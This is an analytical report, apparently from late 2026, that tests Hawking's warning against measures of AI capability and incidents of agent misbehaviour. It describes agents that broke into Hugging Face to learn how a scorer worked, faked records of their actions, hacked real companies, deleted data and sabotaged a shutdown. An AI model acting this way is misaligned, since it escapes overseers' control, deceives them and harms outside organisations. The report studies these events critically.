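| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months. If it doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years. A model that can do a 40-hour task today would then have a successor in late 2028 that can do a 2,560-hour task, which is more than a year of full-time work. This projection depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was seven months, which would mean only an 11-fold increase in two years, to about eleven weeks of work. Faisal's article gives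 3.6 months for the latest models, which would mean a 100-fold increase.

### Why recent values are unreliable

METR can only locate a model's horizon if its tasks include many that the model fails, and the best models now solve most of them. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR warned in May that any value above 16 hours was unreliable on the tasks it then had. The November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer tasks, so the last row of the table isn't strictly comparable with the others.

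The human times are uncertain too. METR's average leaves out people who failed, and METR had to estimate times for some long tasks that nobody completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is much more trustworthy than any single horizon value. The public data can't rule out one remaining source of bias, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

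A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks which take them thirty. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes recent progress more impressive. Models crossed most of the easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, with the horizon doubling about every six months. They then crossed the harder stretch from o1 to Opus 4.6 faster, even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours.

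Forecasters who follow this work have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this guess already felt "much too conservative". If the November figure of a working week, or about 40 hours, is right, the year has ended near the top of her January range.

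### Long tasks, but tidy ones

Gary Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that reliability has always been the main weakness of this kind of AI and that METR's headline number doesn't measure it. He is right about the number, but whether that matters depends on the job. A company can't let an agent run its payroll unsupervised if it fails half the time. However, someone who can make three independent attempts without penalty, each with a 50% chance of success, will succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. Some of the harms people fear from AI allow repeated attempts like this.

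The tasks themselves are the bigger problem. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that they have answers a computer can score, involve no other people or agents, and rarely include penalties for mistakes or limits on resources. He also thinks METR timed too few people, and too many from its own circle. He concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from the graph about whether AI will replace most office workers or endanger anyone. That goes too far, because METR found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, though from very different starting levels. The data were less robust than for software, but they are evidence of a broad trend.

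METR's November update tests the objection directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models that could finish a week's worth of programming to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but badly for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

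Agents are similarly uneven at everyday errands. Several companies and the University of California, Berkeley, built a test called ShellBench from records of how people use agents. It gives an agent emails, calendars, receipts and some phishing attempts to handle. The leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts, as UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reported in November. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded on all three tries at fewer than half the tasks. In one task, the agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time.

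### Two broader measures

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch puts GPT-4 at about 126 points and GPT-6 Astra at 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, according to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

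As a rule of thumb, each five-point rise in the index has accompanied one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At fourteen points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's rate. This agreement is partly expected, because the rule was fitted to the models METR had tested. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures and found it in three that mostly concern programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

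The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be a test that couldn't be passed on stored knowledge. The player enters a small game-like environment without instructions and has to work out the rules. People can solve all the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

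The foundation published a second score for Astra that day, 99.9%. The scores differed because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. The lower score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, and the higher one from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models, but the higher one may be more relevant to judging danger, because nobody uses a model without some harness and people can improve a harness after the model is finished. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had human-level general intelligence. A model that masters unfamiliar games but forgets the school run is hard to place on a single scale with people, which is roughly Russell's point.

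### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion begins when machines design better machines, and AI companies now publish figures on how much of that work their models do. Most are self-reported. Anthropic and OpenAI, in *Research acceleration*, give these:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 1× (2024) | 8× (spring 2026) | Anthropic, self-reported |
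| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Research tasks of 2–4 hours that agents finish alone | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | OpenAI, self-reported |
| Research tasks of 4–8 hours that agents finish alone | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | OpenAI, self-reported |

Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it counts lines of code. The second row is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Staff impressions are even weaker evidence. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*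 (2026), METR called this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's speed is not the same as the company's.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its researchers. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

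If that guess is right, AI adds about 0.7 times the old rate of progress, out of a total increase of 0.9 times. Without AI, the company would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9.

This goes beyond what Anthropic had said in public. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI helps it make two years of progress in one, and in August it reported an acceleration of less than twofold. METR had already criticized Anthropic's February report on the same risk for relying on a small staff survey. It found that the August report too "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private numbers, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Rodriguez adds that, in the latest filing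 for its stock-market launch, Anthropic says it has now crossed the threshold.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and that including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord also gets about 1.4 by treating Mythos as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run. Outsiders can't check the 80% either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would give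 other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He may be right, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

Even a well-established twofold speed-up would fall short of what Hawking described, because an "ever increasing rate" requires the speed-up to keep growing. If the pace of progress goes from 1 to 1.9 and stays there, more capable AI will arrive sooner, but progress won't keep accelerating. The estimates published this autumn don't establish that the speed-up is growing. They rose from at least 1.5 in one Anthropic document to 1.7 in another and then to METR's 1.9, but they mostly cover the same months, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the last increase came from adding newer unreleased models to the data. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, though it has little confidence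 in that conclusion.

AI has so far taken over some of AI research, and progress at one leading company has sped up. This modestly supports Hawking's view.

### What happens on real research tasks

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. According to its own November figures, agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but at 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, though one who works on early training said an agent had suggested important ones. The researchers thought they were still better than AI at picking promising ideas, but one doubted that this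 would last long.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to calculate that agents doing real research work succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after a generous adjustment for unclear instructions. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

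A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. If the growth rates were equal, the gap would only be a delay. Naam's claim about slow growth therefore matters more than the gap.

OpenAI's published percentages suggest that he is half right. Fitting METR's curve to the success rates, with the two groups of tasks treated as three and six hours long, gives an 80% horizon that rises from about 13 minutes in March to 17 in October. The 50% horizon rises from 54 minutes to 141, doubling about every five months. Agents have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones. The calculation is crude, with only two points for each curve, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. But it would explain why Naam and METR reach such different conclusions about the same industry.

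Experiments outside the companies also found that models showed more skill than originality. METR let six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, in a public contest where volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Each model could spend up to $10,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained 1% and 1.5%. By METR's rough estimate, people need about $2,500 for each per cent, so they would have gained about 4% with the same budget. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The study covered only two papers, and stronger models have come out since.

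OpenAI has since rated one of those stronger models, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for AI self-improvement, according to a document Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released to the public. The rating is again OpenAI's own, but a company has little to gain by exaggerating a risk when a higher rating obliges it to add safeguards.

### The 2014 article's own examples

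Hawking and his co-authors imagined superhuman machines "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders". People can check whether AI does these things without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

Of the abilities Hawking described, AI has come closest to out-inventing human researchers, in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of a famous unsolved problem. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches what the manuscript's title claims. The other manuscripts need human referees, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths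 papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) notes that OpenAI warned of possible errors in them. In November Mowshowitz mentioned a claimed Lean proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had not yet examined it.

Rodriguez's claim that the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include both of these, are "now being solved" is premature. The institute that awards the prizes requires publication and two years of general acceptance, and no claim from this autumn can have met that requirement. Still, if even a tenth of the 722 survive scrutiny, one model will have written more sound papers in a few months than most mathematicians do in a career. Mathematics is also where AI ought to do best, because checking an answer is much easier than finding one, whereas testing an idea in biology can mean waiting for cells to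 grow.

The main evidence on manipulation is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford (Hackenburg et al.). The AI systems changed minds more effectively than champion debaters, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are a better test of persuasion than a questionnaire because people have to give up something of their own.

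The study is a preprint, and it measured persuasion, not manipulation. A head of government also has advisers, rivals and time to think, unlike a person in a single conversation. But Hawking and his co-authors may have been wrong to focus on leaders in their 2014 article. Software can hold millions of conversations at once, far more than human canvassers can, and leaders in a democracy depend on the people in those conversations.

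The example about financial markets has the least evidence behind it. The programs behind the Flash Crash moved markets without outsmarting them. General models are now useful to analysts. In one test of finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. But reading accounts well doesn't mean beating the market, because prices already reflect what other good readers know. If every fund buys the same model, none gains an edge from it. A fund whose AI did have an edge would have reason to keep it secret, so outsiders may learn of it late.

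### When forecasters expect human-level AI

Several AI risk researchers changed their forecasts in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Buck Shlegeris now gives about a one-in-three chance that a company builds superintelligence within the next year. OpenAI has set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

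Larger groups expect it later. On the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2026, the typical forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a demanding standard, AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, 2050 as the middle year, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

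Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since a system could transform AI research years before it outperforms nine in ten lawyers, accountants and architects. Forecasters also revise their dates in response to news, and the panel answered half a year before METR's report. But even the slow forecast falls well within the hundred years Hawking allowed in 2015, and hardly any forecasters now support Ng's estimate of a few hundred years.

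The rest of the disagreement is about judgement. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect skill at checkable work to carry over to work that needs judgement, or to be enough by itself to improve AI until it does. Naam expects real work to stay messy. METR's new tests should help to settle this before any of the forecast dates arrive. If models start to design evaluations that METR's staff want to use, the best evidence for a long wait will be gone. Naam will have been right about the charts if models still can't do this in late 2028, when they should be finishing a year's worth of programming according to the four-month trend.

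## What incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions show

AI agents that can finish a week's work worry people more because they don't always follow their instructions. In 2026 several developers disclosed that agents under test had broken into the computers of real organisations without being asked to. These cases differ from accidents in which an agent damages something it has permission to change. Hardly anyone disputes the break-ins, but people disagree about whether they are an early form of what Hawking feared or the result of careless testing.

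### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not intend to release. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves success. The instructions prohibited other methods. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the internet and apart from the other agents.

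Some of the exercises were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of those the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

On 8 July an agent stuck on a task left a request for help on an internal service that other agents could also reach. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI reading records. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000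 messages and files. The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent.

On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them for the others. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's live systems. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of its data-processing servers, gained administrator access to a cluster of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

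A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later, so nobody knows how much further the agents would have gone.

OpenAI was slow to notice, although it had several chances:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave each other messages and reach the internet; an internal team sees some of this |
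| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data |
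| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the connection |

OpenAI took nine days after the break-in to realise that its own agents were probably responsible, or 23 days counting from the alert of 27 June. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion publicly and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, reported it to law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

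### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded from about 1,300 transcripts that the main aim of the attack seemed to be finding out how the automatic scorer worked. The transcripts show the reasoning that models of this kind write out before they act. Fortune (2026) had described the attack in July as an attempt to steal the answers, and OpenAI's account in August was similar.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any exercise, and they could have submitted their flags on the first evening for full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

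The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined it because it might help the group's research into cheating and because, according to the investigators, they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Many also tried to disguise what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions, though all the ones the investigators found were small and obvious trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

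The agents' behaviour matches only part of what Bostrom and Omohundro predicted. They gathered access, credentials and computing power that nobody had given them, as means to an end. But they showed little concern for their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own exercise, and several crashed their own runs to produce information for the others. Bostrom had allowed for this exception for software that can copy itself.

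OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to training. It reviewed the research model's training runs and found that cheating had increased as they went on, and that the training had sometimes rewarded it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it, and received full credit. Training also rewarded agents for probing their surroundings when the proper tools didn't work. As in Russell's example of the polluted river, the agents were rewarded for correct output and not penalised for how they got it.

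The evidence has weak points. Wijk and colleagues could not read a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that the agents had lied. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential material from their report. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. The broad outline is still reliable because Hugging Face had separately reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its side, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

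### The other cases

OpenAI was not alone. The table draws on Hindustan Times and on a list compiled by Tribune Online, a Nigerian news site.

| When (2026) | Developer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April–July | Anthropic | Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations |
| May | Google | A Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies |
| June | OpenAI | A research agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics |
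| July | Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 reportedly entered an outside company's service |
| Autumn (disclosed 18 November) | OpenAI | An agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, but never ran them |

In the Anthropic and Google cases, and reportedly in Meta's, a misconfigured test environment gave the model access to the real internet. One of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7, was told to attack a fictional company. It found a real business with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that real systems then installed. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort, failed, and went on to read a stranger's personal information.

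Opus 4.7 mostly did what its testers had asked, but to the wrong target. Although this is alarming for the affected business, it is weaker evidence of misalignment than the Hugging Face attack, where the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task.

OpenAI's November disclosure is harder to classify. The agent wrote its scripts after a reset had wiped its working context. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that this was a side effect of training its models to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. No email was sent, so the case is minor as a security matter. It is more interesting as evidence about causes, because the published explanation includes neither an impossible exercise nor a scorer.

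Models under test have also tried to manipulate people. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 actions in which models tended towards social engineering, which means tricking people into giving help or access. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

### Counting the incidents

All these cases came to light because a company or a testing body chose to publish them. The Loss of Control Observatory tries to count incidents elsewhere, including those involving ordinary users. The AI Security Institute funds it, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, publishes its figures. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) puts the Observatory's count at more than 300 reported incidents in July, almost double June's, and more than 1,600 for 2026 by late August. In some, agents allegedly posed as their users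 to approve their own requests. Most of the incidents did no significant harm.

The Observatory counted a record 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, only about 8% more than the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The near-doubling in July followed a dip between the two peaks, so it makes the longer-term rise look sharper than it was.

Its researchers also warn that the counts rely on what people post publicly on X. The number of reports depends on how many people use agents, how often agents misbehave, and how often users post about it. Suppose agents run 10 million sessions in a month and misbehave in one of every 10,000. If users report 15% of those 1,000 incidents on X, there will be 150 reports. If a famous case then makes users twice as likely to post, there will be 300 reports the next month, even though the agents behave as before. Hugging Face and OpenAI made their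 announcements in the second half of July, and these may well have had this effect.

The same weakness can also hide incidents. A company whose agent misbehaves on a private network has a strong incentive not to report it. The Observatory's researchers think a growing share of the incidents involve serious deception, and a share depends less than a total on how many people use agents. But people are more likely to post about a machine that deceived them than about one that only ignored an instruction. The counts are good evidence that ordinary users run into this behaviour, but they don't reliably show how fast it is growing.

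### Agents that interfere with a shutdown

An operator who loses control of an agent will want to switch it off. In September, a team from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford released a preprint on what happens when another agent is given that job. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) identifies the Stuttgart researcher as Thilo Hagendorff. Across 17 models, agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which relies on a report by the technology site Golem.de. Stuttgarter Zeitung's headline describes agents sabotaging their own shutdown, a different and more alarming claim.

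The agents tried to change the shutdown scripts or delete important files, and some discussed how to avoid setting off warnings. One described the shutdown as attempted murder. According to the Bulgarian news report *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, the researchers stress that none of this means the AI is conscious.

The conditions that changed the rate are more informative than the average. Agents interfered more often when more of them were present and when the shutdown seemed final. They interfered less when the target was a stranger or when their surroundings made shutdowns look routine. An explicit ban reduced the sabotage but did not end it. Giving the agents an unrelated task nearly ended it, although rates rose again if the task itself triggered the shutdown.

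Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, these agents had no goal that a shutdown would frustrate, since the researchers had told them only to examine their environment. They sabotaged more in dramatic scenarios than in routine ones, so they may have been reproducing the way people write about loyalty and death. That would help explain the behaviour, but an operator still couldn't shut the agents down, so agents should not have access to their own off switch.

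Other experiments have had mixed results. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz had found models deceiving people and stealing data to keep other models running, behavior the researchers called "peer preservation". Schlatter and colleagues had earlier tested whether models resist their own shutdown. Partway through a series of questions, they warned models that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown, then counted how many still managed to answer later questions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of the results for twelve of the models could be taken as evidence against widespread resistance.

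The same paper separates three claims that people often confuse: that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will too unless developers take substantial steps to prevent it, and that future systems will resist when the consequence would be an existential catastrophe. The experiments support the first claim, at least in the laboratory. Hawking's warning depends on something like the third. Evidence for that would have to include systems that resist shutdown when the request and the reasons for it are clear and the stakes are high.

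### Loss of control or bad testing

Stuart Russell thinks the warning has already begun to come true. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," he told the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November 2026. His main example was OpenAI. He said its agents escaped, broke into Hugging Face, and then came back and took over a large part of OpenAI's own computers. He added that such events had so far stayed in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets.

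His summary slightly oversimplifies what happened. Agents did gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure on 19 July, but OpenAI says this activity was separate from the events at Hugging Face and that some of it involved a different model. It also reports no effect on customers' data or its products. Still, for days OpenAI could not reliably direct or constrain its agents, which counts as loss of control. It stopped them without any struggle, but only after it found out what they were doing.

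Two writers in Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The writers say that training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a badly secured sandbox, with the company's standard safeguards off. They compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits to find out where it breaks. Tribune Online also blames weak containment rather than malice.

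The critics' account explains several facts well. The agents mostly discussed unsolved exercises, and they were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work on a problem. OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model will attack systems outside its task, and in preliminary experiments it found that the attack rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the setup its customers use. Russell's reading better explains other facts. The agents continued after recognising that they were out of bounds, nearly all of those present joined in, and trained staff saw the signs and let the tests continue. Models from four companies have also broken into outside systems, so problems at one company can't fully explain the incidents.

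Whether AI agents have a will of their own matters less than either side suggests. Hawking attributed the risk to competence rather than malice, and compared people to ants in the way of a hydroelectric project. Hugging Face was similarly in the way of an agent's exam. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A reader of the blog Planned Obsolescence, where one of the investigators had called the attack "a major warning shot", suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help it do so. The reader offered this as a simpler explanation, but it is close to what Omohundro predicted.

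The critics have explained how misalignment arose in this case, which does not show that it was absent. OpenAI itself calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The critics' stronger point is that the problem is specific to certain conditions, which developers can change. The incident also lacked the superhuman ability and the resistance to being shut down that Hawking's scenario requires.

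How agents behave once developers have fixed the known causes would help show which reading is right. A company could test this by removing the rewards for cheating and giving its newer agents ordinary, solvable work with every safeguard on, while leaving them what look like real chances to gain by exceeding their permissions. If the critics are right, the agents should very rarely take those chances, and this should stay true as the models improve, whereas if Russell is right, the behaviour should keep coming back in forms that developers didn't anticipate. OpenAI's hundredfold drop fits the critics' prediction, but the test copied an incident that OpenAI already understood, so it can't show what happens in a new situation. A low rate per agent may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because at Hugging Face one agent found a way in and hundreds followed.

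According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded all three questions. OpenAI has also encrypted the research model and barred its own researchers from using it, which is a sensible precaution but leaves the most informative experiment undone.

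### The pauses

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 18 August it announced a wider but shorter pause, of two weeks, in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside firms and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

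Incidents continued despite these measures. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. By 25 September the company had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool-using operation of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards. Three days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for public release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

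OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to both sides. The company had intended the model for the public, so the problem was no longer confined to an unusual research prototype. But OpenAI found the problem in testing and acted on it, which is how ordinary engineering should work.

Hindustan Times writes that AI companies call for a slower pace but never seem to follow through. This is slightly unfair, since the companies did pause, presumably at high cost, but the pauses were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least some of the work it paused in September has resumed. Outsiders can't tell from the version number whether 6.2 is a repaired 6.1 or a separately trained model.

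## What AI has done so far in attacks on utilities and encryption

No person directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but power and water companies have more reason, for now, to worry about people who use AI as a tool, such as criminals and foreign intelligence services. Such an attack doesn't require a misaligned model, because the model only has to do what its user wants. The danger today's systems pose to critical infrastructure therefore depends largely on how much they add to what these people could already do.

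### From the office to the machinery

A utility normally keeps its operational technology on a separate network from the office computers that handle email, billing and customer records. Someone who breaks into the office network can steal data or demand a ransom, but can't yet open a valve. Engineers put barriers such as firewalls and separate passwords between the two networks, and some plants don't connect them. Equipment differs from plant to plant, so an attacker who gets across still has to work out what each piece does and then get past the independent cut-offs.

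In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after spending months inside the networks of three electricity distributors. Crews restored power within hours, largely by operating the breakers by hand.

Attackers can sometimes cause a shutdown without reaching the machinery. In 2021 criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline itself for several days as a precaution.

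For attacks on the machinery, a rough count of the harmful ones in a year is

*N* × *a* × *b* × *c*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *a* the share that get into the office network, *b* the share of those that cross into operational technology, and *c* the share of those that do serious physical harm. With 1,000 attempts and shares of 20%, 5% and 10%, the result is one a year. If AI tripled the number of attempts and doubled *b*, there would be six, even if it taught nobody anything new about damaging a pump.

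### The Monterrey water utility

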